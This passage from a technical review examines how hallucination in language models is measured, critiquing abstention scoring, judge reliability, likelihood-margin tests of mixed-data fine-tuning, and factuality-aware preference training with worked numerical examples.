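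That version also shows that accuracy reveals little about errors. On the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published scores imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. The company's "hallucination rate" divides the wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to get right. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69% by that measure but would be 22% by Wei and colleagues' definition. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if their denominators match. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the company's overall index now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

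A net score treats one error as cancelling one correct answer, so a guess pays when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. That is too lenient for a question about a drug dose and too strict for a quiz. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. The rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) is a convenient form of this idea. For a stated threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

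p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so answering pays only when p is above τ. Kalai and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At the two highest thresholds, all four would have scored better by never answering.

### What a count of written answers can miss

Most of these tests use short questions with a single correct answer. Kaplan and colleagues used four relations, such as a place's country or a work's language, and chose ones on which the model was already strong. Haas and colleagues found that the original SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and that a third of all its questions asked for a date. A model's score on such a set could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with its general reliability. Gekhman and colleagues warn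 that their method would need changes for long answers, where one response can contain both true and false statements. None of these sets includes the error in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where the response was a sound worked solution to the wrong problem.

The answer keys and judges make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* page estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark the same responses ten times and found that its grades often differed for hedged answers and approximate numbers. Abstentions are especially hard to label. *TIAR* (2026) uses the judge from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets of questions that often call for abstention, and cites an accuracy of 82.3% against human labels. *DeclineCraft* (2026) had a better judge, and two models from other families agreed with it on 92.8% and 86.8% of labels.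 Most disagreements were over responses that both abstained and denied the question's premise.

Errors like these can hide part of a real change. Suppose a judge mislabels 17.7% of abstentions as answers and the same share of answers as abstentions. If fine-tuning cut a model's abstention rate from 40% to 20%, the judge would report a fall from about 44% to 31%, or 13 points instead of 20. The distortion gets worse if fine-tuning also changes how the model phrases its doubts. Wording can matter even in multiple-choice tests. In a separate index for models that make decisions, Artificial Analysis (2026) now varies the wording of the "I don't know" option across ten alternatives.

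Careful behavioural testing also requires many samples. SLiCK needs 170 answers per fact, and Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million to sort their data. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses per training question to find the ones their model could not answer. A likelihood margin needs only two scored responses per question. Rare errors require the most sampling. A researcher needs about 3,000 answers to a question to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand answers.

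Tests that save compute by taking one answer per question can miss a change in progress. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong answer 0.1, and fine-tuning moves these to 0.6 and 0.4. The fact would still be HighlyKnown under SLiCK, because that category depends only on greedy answers. Sampling would reveal the change. At the setting Gekhman and colleagues used, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the expected number of correct answers in 16 would fall from 15.8 to 11.1. The two likelihoods would show the same shift without sampling, provided the researcher had chosen that wrong answer to score.

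## Whether the mixed-data margin measures hallucination

Deng and colleagues inferred hallucination because the margin was narrower after training on mixed data than after training on a single direction. This inference holds only if y− represents a hallucination and the margins of the different models measure the same thing, and both conditions are doubtful.

### What the dispreferred response represents

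In HH-RLHF, y− is the reply that people liked less. In the less popular reply to "How do you cheat in poker?", the assistant says it hasn't studied the topic and offers to think about it together. This is evasive but makes no false claim about poker. Other researchers write a false answer to a factual question and use it as y−. Deng and colleagues use the worked answer to the reversed question, which is usually mathematically sound.

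In the example about the equation a³ + b⁴ + c⁵ = d¹¹, y− even contains a correct answer to the forward question, which asks for any quadruple that satisfies the equation and the limit on abc. It gives (128, 32, 16, 4) and shows that both conditions hold.

The overlap comes from turning each answer into a new question, so one question can contain the conclusion of the other question's answer. In this example, the forward question gives the exponents that the reverse answer derives, and the reverse question gives the quadruples that the forward answer derives. A model scoring y− can therefore copy some of the response's key numbers from the question, and those tokens could be likely even if the model would never write y− there.

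Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether a misplaced answer counts. Kim and colleagues' definition could include it if the model gave it confidently. The judging instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) would usually exclude it, because they reserve the label for answers that give a specific value for the requested attribute, such as a name or a city, and classify off-topic answers as "refusal". A model that began answering the wrong questions would therefore appear to have become more cautious.

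Even if a misplaced answer counts as hallucination, a narrow margin is a poor sign of confident error. A model that strongly preferred the misplaced answer would have a large negative Δ, whereas a Δ just above zero looks more like indecision. Other measures also confuse uncertainty with confident error. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that expressions of uncertainty scored higher than confident errors.

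### Familiarity with the text

Only the mixed model was trained on both y+ and y−. Training on a text makes it more likely, and part of that increase has nothing to do with the question. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model can learn from responses alone. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 good responses without the instructions. The resulting model won 43% of head-to-head comparisons with a normally fine-tuned model, against 2.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

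The part of a response's likelihood that does not depend on the question can be called familiarity. It affects the single-direction margins and the mixed margin differently. Deng and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it follows directly from their definition of Δ. Let A(y|x) be the ALP of response y after question x. Let xf and yf be the forward question and its answer, and xr and yr the reverse question and its answer. The margins for the two questions are

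Δ(forward) = A(yf|xf) − A(yr|xf)

Δ(reverse) = A(yr|xr) − A(yf|xr)

Each margin compares two different texts after the same question. Averaging the margins and regrouping the terms gives

mean Δ = ½ {[A(yf|xf) − A(yf|xr)] + [A(yr|xr) − A(yr|xf)]}

Each square bracket now compares the same text after two different questions. The difference, called the question effect, is how much more likely a response is after its own question than after the paired one. If training raises the ALP of yf by 0.5 after every question, Δ(forward) rises by 0.5, Δ(reverse) falls by 0.5, and their mean stays the same.

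The mixed model's margin covers 50 questions in each direction, so the effect of familiarity cancels out and only the effect of the question remains. The margin reported for the forward-only model covers only forward questions, so it includes the difference in familiarity between a text the model trained on and one it did not. The invented numbers below show how much this can matter.

| Average log-probability | Forward-only model | Mixed model |
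|---|---|---|
| Forward answer after forward question | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Reverse answer after forward question | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| Reverse answer after reverse question | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Forward answer after reverse question | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Margin on forward questions | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Margin on reverse questions | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Mean margin, equal to the mean question effect | 0.075 | 0.10 |

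On forward questions, this example shows the pattern Deng and colleagues found in distribution. The mixed model gives y+ a lower likelihood and y− a higher one than the forward-only model does, so its margin is much narrower. But its mean question effect is larger, so by this measure it is slightly better at matching answers to questions.

### A fairer comparison

Deng and colleagues also tested each single-direction model on questions from the other direction, so they recorded the scores needed to check whether this happened. Averaging each model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution margins would give its mean question effect, which could be compared with the mixed model's margin of 0.05 to 0.1. The paper shows these scores only as curves and gives a number only for the mixed model's margin.

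The out-of-distribution margins would also test the familiarity explanation. If familiarity made the single-direction margins wide, those models should have small or negative margins on questions from the other direction, as in the −0.45 above. Wide margins there would mean that familiarity could not explain the difference. This could happen, because a model can connect a question with a suitable answer without training on that kind of question. Hewitt and colleagues found that models trained only on poems or Python code still wrote biographies and recipes when asked.

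The familiarity problem is greatest when the test items were also training items, as Deng and colleagues' probe items appear to have been. On new items, a forward-only model would be familiar only with the general style of forward answers. That could still matter, because forward and reverse answers may differ in style. For example, when R1 wrote the reverse solutions, it was told to give a complete and concise answer and to put every numerical answer in a box.

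Two texts in the same style can still differ in other ways. Hewitt and colleagues compared the likelihood of the right response to an instruction with that of a good response to a different instruction. The right response was more likely in 80.4% of cases for the original Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Fine-tuning greatly improved the models' answers but barely changed these percentages. Short responses have an advantage because the comparison uses the probability of the whole response, and this probably explains some of the failures.

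*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives another reason for caution about comparing different texts. Across its pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, the two log-probabilities were correlated, but the correlation generally weakened as the sentences' meanings diverged. Subtracting one log-probability from the other therefore removes less irrelevant variation when the texts differ in content, as forward and reverse solutions do.

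Scoring the same text in two contexts avoids much of this problem. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) does this with 4,374 test items, each with two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. One target places the piano to Ali's right, and the other places it to Ali's left. A model gets full credit if each target is more likely in the context it matches than in the other, and half credit if only one is. A model that ignores the context scores 50%, however common either sentence is.

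The same rule would work for Deng and colleagues' pairs, by counting how often each worked answer is more likely after its own question than after the paired question. The test can reveal real weaknesses, since the best of the 20 models that Ivanova and colleagues tested scored 80%, against 95% for people. But surface features still affected the results, as the models did worse on items with more words.

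### How small a margin of 0.05 is

Over 1,000 tokens, a Δ of 0.05 adds up to 50 nats, or odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to one in favor of y+. In the mixed model, the mean margin equals the mean question effect, so a typical answer is more likely after its own question than after the paired one by the same factor.

A Δ of 0.05 could come from a small effect on every token or a large effect on a few. The right question might make each of the 1,000 tokens about 5% more likely, or it might add 2.5 nats to each of 20 decisive tokens, making them about 12 times as likely, and leave the other 980 unchanged. Both patterns total 50 nats and give a Δ of 0.05.

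Teacher forcing makes the second pattern plausible for a memorized answer, because the model needs the question mainly to predict the opening.

In the extreme case, a model memorizes both answers perfectly and almost always starts with the right one. When an answer follows the wrong question, the model gives its first token a log-probability of −10. Teacher forcing then supplies that token, and the model predicts the other 999 tokens with near certainty. The total question effect is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so Δ is 0.01. This is well below the margin that Deng and colleagues reported, yet the model would write the paired answer only about once in 22,000 attempts.

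This example also shows that memorization can shrink the question effect itself, which limits the two-way mean. When a text is easy to predict from its earlier tokens, the question adds little to the prediction. The mixed model may have memorized both answers, while a forward-only model could have memorized only one. A larger two-way mean in the forward-only model would therefore not prove that mixing made the model worse at matching answers to questions.

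Researchers who work with long documents have faced a similar problem with averages. They usually report perplexity, e to the power of −ALP, which is lower for more likely texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several studies found perplexity on long texts did not correlate with how well models understood them. LongPPL, a version that counts only the tokens that depend on the wider context, did correlate well with performance.

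According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), LongPPL chooses those tokens by using a reference model to score each token twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby chunk of text. It selects a token if the full context makes it clearly more likely, unless the token is still hard to predict with that context. Researchers could adapt this to the mixed-data margin by scoring each token with and without the question. Each response would need enough selected tokens, because LongPPL became unstable with fewer than ten.

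Context can affect many tokens, however. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the amount of preceding text available to models. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became more likely, and they consistently outnumbered those that became less likely. If a question works the same way, its effect could be spread over much of the answer.

Focusing on selected tokens also failed to help in one test on reasoning chains. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several measures of how effective different kinds of chain were for Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. This is weak evidence against selecting the tokens that depend on a question, because the chains were short and LongPPL was designed for long documents. Deng and colleagues report only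 averages, so their margin could reflect either a concentrated or a spread-out effect.

### What averaging and truncation hide

The figure of 50 nats is an average, so it can hide pairs in the wrong order. If 80 of the 100 probe questions had a Δ of 0.15 and the other 20 had a Δ of −0.15, the mean would be 0.09, and the model would prefer the paired answer for one question in five. If every question had a Δ of 0.09, the mean would be the same, but the model would never prefer the paired answer. The share of negative margins would distinguish these cases, but Deng and colleagues do not report it.

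The total gap also depends on response length. A response of 300 tokens with a Δ of 0.05 has a total gap of 15 nats, which is far below 50 nats but still gives odds of about three million to one. Dividing by the number of tokens does not fully remove the effect of length, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), adding a long string of nonsense words before a short, meaningful sentence lowered its perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. This raised ALP by about 1.1 nats per token, more than ten times the mixed model's margin.

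If y+ is much longer than y−, it may have a higher ALP for reasons unrelated to the question. This bias remains in a single-direction margin but largely cancels in the two-way mean, because each bracket scores the same tokens twice. The mean still weights short and long answers equally, so each token in a short answer counts for more.

In Deng and colleagues' data, a response is a reasoning chain followed by the final answer, so the 1,000-token limit leaves the answer unscored if the chain is longer than that. A long limit can also dilute an early difference. If all 20 decisive tokens came in the first 200, Δ would be 0.25 with a 200-token limit and 0.05 with a 1,000-token limit. Reporting Δ at several limits would have shown whether the difference came early or late.

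### A margin is not a change in likelihood

Deng and colleagues use Δ as a stand-in for Δ log π in Ren and Sutherland's formula, where π is the model's probability. The symbols look alike, but Δ log π is the change in one response's log-probability over a training step, whereas Δ compares two responses at a single checkpoint. The two are related as follows:

final Δ = starting Δ + total change in ALP(y+) − total change in ALP(y−)

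The formula concerns changes during training. A final margin of 0.08 would mean no overall change if the margin started at 0.08, but a loss of most of it if it started at 0.30. The starting margin could be small in this experiment because the paired answers share so much content. Measuring it before fine-tuning would show how much training changed it.

Deng and colleagues also treat ALP as reflecting A, one of the formula's three factors. The two correspond only approximately, because A in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* is a matrix that adjusts the changes in the logits, not a log-probability.

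The theory makes a prediction that is easier to test. Training on yf after xf should also raise the likelihood of yf after xr, in both the forward-only model and the mixed one. The forward-only model's in-distribution margin cannot show this increase because it does not include the likelihood of yf after xr.

### What would show a real loss

The best reply to these objections is that a weak question effect would be a problem whether or not it is called hallucination. If the question has little influence on which answer is likely, the model is poor at matching answers to questions. The cancellation of familiarity is an advantage here, because it lets the mixed margin measure the question effect more directly than the single-direction margins do.

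Deng and colleagues found that the mixed model gave y+ a lower likelihood than the single-direction models did. This finding also avoids the problem of unequal familiarity, because it compares the same answers after the same questions, and all the models trained on their data for the same number of epochs. It suggests that mixing interfered with learning the right answers. It does not show that the model became more likely to give the paired answer, because the lost probability could have gone to other responses.

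Several controls would help to show whether mixing weakened the link between questions and answers.

| Control | Result that would point to a real loss |
|---|---|
| Average both directions for every model | The mixed model has a clearly smaller mean margin than either single-direction model |
| Train a forward model on the reverse answers too, without their questions | This model has a wider margin on forward questions than the mixed model |
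| Subtract each response's ALP without a question | The mixed model still has a narrower margin on forward questions than the forward-only model |
| Score each answer after an unrelated question | In the mixed model, the paired question makes the answer much more likely than an unrelated question does |
| Score the opening and the question-dependent tokens separately | The gap remains small on these tokens |
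| Use pairs that none of the models trained on | The mixed model still has the smallest mean question effect |
| Record each pair's margin before and after fine-tuning | Mixed training narrows the margins and makes more of them negative |

Averaging both directions is the easiest control because Deng and colleagues already have the scores. The training control is more informative. It uses Hewitt and colleagues' method of training on responses alone, so both models see the same answers equally often, but only the mixed model is trained to connect the reverse answers with their questions. If the mixed model's forward margin were still narrower, unequal exposure to the texts could not be the reason.

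Subtracting a no-question score requires no further training. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Surface Form Competition* to improve how language models choose answers in multiple-choice tests. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". This reduces the advantage of common phrases. For example, "whirlpool bath" is the best of the options for a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, but it is an unusual phrase.

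For a forward question, the corrected margin is

[A(yf|xf) − A(yf|neutral)] − [A(yr|xf) − A(yr|neutral)]

If the forward-only model in the invented example gave yf an ALP of −0.30 and yr an ALP of −0.80 after the neutral prompt, the correction would lower its margin on forward questions from 0.60 to 0.10, the same as the mixed model's uncorrected margin. The correction would not change the mean margin over both directions, because each neutral score is added once and subtracted once.

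The neutral prompt needs to be chosen carefully, however. Holtzman and colleagues used one suited to the task because they found that probabilities without any context varied wildly. Their correction did not help on every test. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 43.8% with length-normalized scores to 58.0%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, from 77.2% to 53.5%.

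## Whether a likelihood margin predicts what a model writes

Even a margin that perfectly measured the effect of the question could be a poor predictor of a model's answers, because the model can write many things besides the two scored responses. Some studies have compared likelihoods directly with written answers, while others have trained models to widen the margin and then checked whether their answers improved.

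### Ranking accuracy and win rate

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of response pairs correctly on common datasets, where random guessing would give 50%. On AlpacaFarm, where several people rated each pair, four such models scored 53% to 54% with length-normalized likelihoods and 40% to 42% without normalization. The lower scores probably reflect length, since people often prefer the longer response, which tends to have a lower total likelihood.

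Models that write very differently can have almost the same ranking accuracy. With normalization, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked 53.0% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, and the chat version ranked 53.4% correctly. Models can also score high because the pairs are easy. On one synthetic dataset, most of the 7-billion-parameter models scored above 90%, but the far weaker GPT-2 also reached 81.5%.

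In theory, DPO should produce much better rankings. Chen and colleagues show that a model that perfectly optimized the DPO loss, using accurate data on people's preferences, would satisfy

p*(y+ | x) / p*(y− | x) = [p₀(y+ | x) / p₀(y− | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

where p* is the ideal model, p₀ is the reference model and α is the share of people who prefer y+. Suppose the reference model makes y− 100 times as likely as y+, but three people in four prefer y+. Then α / (1 − α) is 3, and with β at 0.1 the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The ideal model would favor y+ by about 590 to 1. Real training stops far short of this. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

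Some of these failures hardly matter. In one of the hardest pairs to learn, a user has been asking about VPN services. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further tips, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-likelihood for the short reply was 458 nats higher. To make the long reply the more likely one, DPO with β at 0.1 would have to reduce the loss on this pair from 0.69 to about 10⁻²⁰. But a model can give good advice about VPNs without that exact paragraph ever becoming likely.

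Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers one model's written answer to another's. They saved checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one epoch of DPO and had each checkpoint answer 500 training prompts. A GPT-4 judge compared these answers with the reference model's. Early on, while the weights were still close to their starting values, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

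They found a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference model's term in the DPO loss by nine different values between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the multiplier was 1.25 or more, which kept the reference model's influence strong. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability a model gained in pretraining.

The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and consists of plotted trends without correlation coefficients. Win rate also measures which answer a judge prefers, and that answer is not always the true one. Still, if the relationship between margin and win rate can reverse within a single training run, a wider margin is not a reliable sign of better answers.

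### One rival is not enough

A model that always writes its most likely next token gives the right one-token answer only if that answer beats every alternative. Kaplan and colleagues therefore define a fact's margin as its lead over the strongest competitor:

m = s(correct answer) − max s(any other answer)

Here s is the logit of an answer. For one-token answers, a difference in logits equals a difference in log-probabilities, so m is a likelihood margin in which y− is the wrong answer that is currently most likely. The margin over any other wrong answer is at least as large as m. If the margin over a particular wrong answer is negative, the model's answer is wrong, but a positive margin doesn't show that it is right.

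In the invented example below, a researcher tracks the question "Which country is Milan in?" and has chosen Greece as y−.

| | Italy | France | Greece | Margin over Greece | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before fine-tuning | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Logits after fine-tuning | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

The likelihood margin over Greece has grown, but the model now answers "France". To detect this, the researcher would have had to score France as well, or recompute the most likely alternative at each checkpoint.

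For longer answers, a model may fail to write the correct answer even when it is more likely than every alternative. Suppose the first token of the correct answer has probability 0.4 and every later token has probability 1. Two wrong answers share a first token of probability 0.6 and then split evenly, so each has probability 0.3. The correct answer is the most likely of the three, but a model that takes the most likely token at each step will start with the other token and write a wrong answer. Such a model writes y+ exactly only if each token of y+ is more likely than the best alternative at its position. In a worked solution of 1,000 tokens, one token that fails this condition is enough to make the model depart from y+, and Δ averages that token with the other 999. The model may still reach a correct solution another way, but comparing y+ with y− would not show this.

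### How a wide margin might protect a fact

Kaplan and colleagues use m in a formula for the chance that fine-tuning makes a model forget a fact. They treat the model's factual knowledge as a single memory that links a vector for each subject, such as Milan, to a vector for its answer, such as Italy. Each new fact adds a link, which also changes the scores for an old subject by an amount proportional to the overlap ρ between the new and old subjects' vectors.

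With many new facts, these changes push in different directions and partly cancel. What remains is a random fluctuation whose size grows with the accumulated overlap, S, which is the sum of ρ² over all the new facts. The model forgets the old fact if the fluctuation lifts a competitor past the correct answer. The formula is

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η √(S / d)))

where η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors and g is a decreasing function. The margin m is measured before fine-tuning, so the formula concerns which facts are at risk.

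Suppose g is the upper tail of a normal distribution and the fluctuation has a typical size of 1 after 10,000 new facts. A fact with a margin of 2 then has a 2.3% chance of being forgotten. After 40,000 similar new facts, S is four times as large and the fluctuation is twice as large, so the chance rises to 16%. A fact with a margin of 4 would have a 2.3% chance after the same 40,000 facts.

The derivation treats the memory as linear, ignores higher-order effects of the learning rate, and assumes that the subjects' vectors stay fixed, although Kaplan and colleagues measured those vectors moving during training. It also assumes that answer vectors point in random directions, that every new fact has a different answer, and that no new fact shares the old fact's answer. Their data violates the last two assumptions, because the same country names appear many times. They call the normal approximation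 a heuristic and use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

That caution is justified. Random place identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them would give an S of at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S cannot exceed 10,000. Yet the identifiers caused at most 4 points of forgetting, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. If the measured similarities were the overlaps in the formula, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, so the overlap that matters may be much smaller than the measured similarity.

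The experiments with invented names also did not vary the margin m, so the protective effect of a wide margin is mainly a prediction. The larger loss on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones is consistent with that prediction, since less reliable answers probably have narrower margins. Even if the prediction is correct, a narrow margin before training would mean a fact is vulnerable, whereas Deng and colleagues measured a margin after training and took it as a sign that harm had already occurred.

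### A bound on generated errors

A more general link between likelihoods and written errors comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify text. Let Nₑ be the number of plausible errors and Nᵥ the number of plausible valid texts. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/Nₑ. Half of its test cases are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The bound is

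rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × classification error rate − Nᵥ / Nₑ − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own output and the training text fall above the threshold.

Twice the classification error rate equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid text below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/Nₑ, so if 10% of the errors are above it, the model must generate those errors more than 10% of the time. If 30% of valid text is below the threshold, the share of the model's own output below it must be within δ of 30%. The valid texts below the threshold each have a probability of at most 1/Nₑ, so they have a total probability of at most Nᵥ/Nₑ, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

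A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, the model must answer wrongly at least 37% of the time.

The proof assumes that all the training text is valid, and the bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its training loss. This argument is weaker after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective, or after many epochs on a small dataset, which can make the model fit the training examples at the expense of other text.

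The bound does not justify a test on a single pair, because it averages over all plausible errors and uses an absolute threshold. Both responses in a pair could fall on the same side of that threshold even if one is far more likely than the other. The bound also works in only one direction, since a model that classifies text well may still generate errors.

A second theorem, for multiple choice, is closer to a pair test. If every question has one correct answer and C − 1 wrong ones, the rate of generated errors is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the error rate of the best threshold classifier obtainable from the same kind of model. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct ending is "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. A model that predicts each word from only the previous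 two gives the endings the same probabilities after both phrases, so it must be wrong at least half the time.

Deng and colleagues' pairs have the same structure, since each worked answer is correct for one question and wrong for the other. But the theorem assumes that the model can write only the listed answers. With only two answers, the summed gap would determine the error rate exactly, at 1 / (1 + e^gap). A gap of 2 nats would give an error rate of 12%, and a gap of 5 nats would give 0.7%. A model that writes a worked solution could write many more answers than the two in a pair, so the gap between those two doesn't determine how often it makes errors.

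### Answers that win comparisons but rarely appear

Scoring more pairs does not by itself solve the problem. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be the answer's likelihood, or the probability that the model calls the answer true, or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

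One study tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the correct one if it was missing. A probe ranked the answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate when the model had never written it. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. Likelihoods and written answers may therefore both miss some of what a model has stored. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, so part of its success may come from learning what correct answers look like.

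A model can also rank the correct answer above nearly every wrong one and still rarely write it. Suppose it gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.9896, the correct answer 0.0005 and each of 99 other wrong answers 0.0001. The correct answer is more likely than 99 of the 100 wrong answers, but the model writes it only once in 2,000 attempts on average. Ranking accuracy is 99% because every comparison counts equally, even though the model almost always writes the one wrong answer it ranks above the correct one.

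### Training on pairs that differ in truth

If a wider margin between true and false responses makes answers more truthful, training for it should reduce hallucination. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tried this with F-DPO, a variant of DPO. They began with a public preference dataset in which the preferred response is sometimes less accurate. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response as factual or hallucinated, and a language model wrote false versions of some correct answers. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

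F-DPO changes ordinary DPO in two ways. It swaps the two responses wherever the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. For pairs with a factual y+ and a hallucinated y−, it also changes the loss to

L = −log σ(M − βλ)

where M is the reward margin and λ is 100. For all other pairs, the loss is the same as in DPO.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the models' written answers on held-out prompts. It scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the hallucination rates for the five models on which Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

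| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | New loss without swapping | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in four of these five models, so training for a wider margin doesn't protect against hallucination when people don't reliably prefer accurate responses. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven models in the study, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated slightly more than before training. The difference is unlikely to be noise, since the rate over three runs with Llama-3.2-1B averaged 29% with F-DPO and 41% with DPO.

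The new loss seems to have had a larger effect than the swapping in four of the five models, which suggests that the margin accounts for most of the effect. But the new loss also changes how much each pair counts. In DPO, a pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−M), so it shrinks as the margin grows. If β is 0.1, this factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.05 once M reaches 3. The new loss replaces it with σ(10 − M), which stays above 0.99 over the same range. Pairs that differ in truth therefore keep their full influence while the others lose theirs.

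The effect on unswapped pairs is even more important. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the other is factual, the paper's formula reverses the sign of the added term, and the loss becomes −log σ(M + 10). Such a pair contributes almost no gradient from the start of training. If the formula is applied as written, the new loss without swapping therefore almost eliminates the influence of the misleading pairs, so that column of the table also reflects better data. A cleaner test would remove those pairs from ordinary DPO and repeat the remaining pairs in which only one response is factual.

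Chaduvula and colleagues also varied λ and found that reward margins rose with it in all the models. In Qwen2.5-14B, judged factuality and win rate rose as well. This is some evidence that margins and written answers can improve together when y+ is true and y− is false. However, λ controls both the margin and the weight of the pairs, so the result doesn't show which of them improved the answers.

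The judge's factuality scores may also reflect more than factuality. In one example, a user asks for help bypassing an agency's encryption. The judge gave the DPO model's compliant answer a factuality score of 1 because it promoted illegal actions, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. Some of the fall in measured hallucination may therefore come from more refusals. The large gain for Qwen3-8B also did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 other prompts, where its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO, or about ten more answers.

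### Multiple choice and written answers on TruthfulQA

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5-14B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In the benchmark's multiple-choice form, researchers compare the likelihoods the model assigns to listed answers, and the model writes nothing. MC1 is the share of questions for which the correct answer is more likely than every listed false one, so it applies the strongest-competitor test to a fixed list. MC2 is the share of the listed answers' total probability that goes to true answers. For written answers, they report ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches reference answers.

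| Training | MC1 | MC2 | ROUGE-L of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 35.7% | 0.315 |
| SFT | 37.1% | 28.6% | 0.363 |
| SFT on factual responses | 39.3% | 29.6% | 0.383 |
| DPO | 47.2% | 36.2% | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 58.5% | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The likelihood scores and text scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Across all seven versions in the study, including two that combined SFT with preference training, the rank correlation between MC1 and ROUGE-L is about −0.9. Judging by the likelihood scores alone, SFT on factual responses appears to have done considerable harm, even though it is the best method by the text scores.

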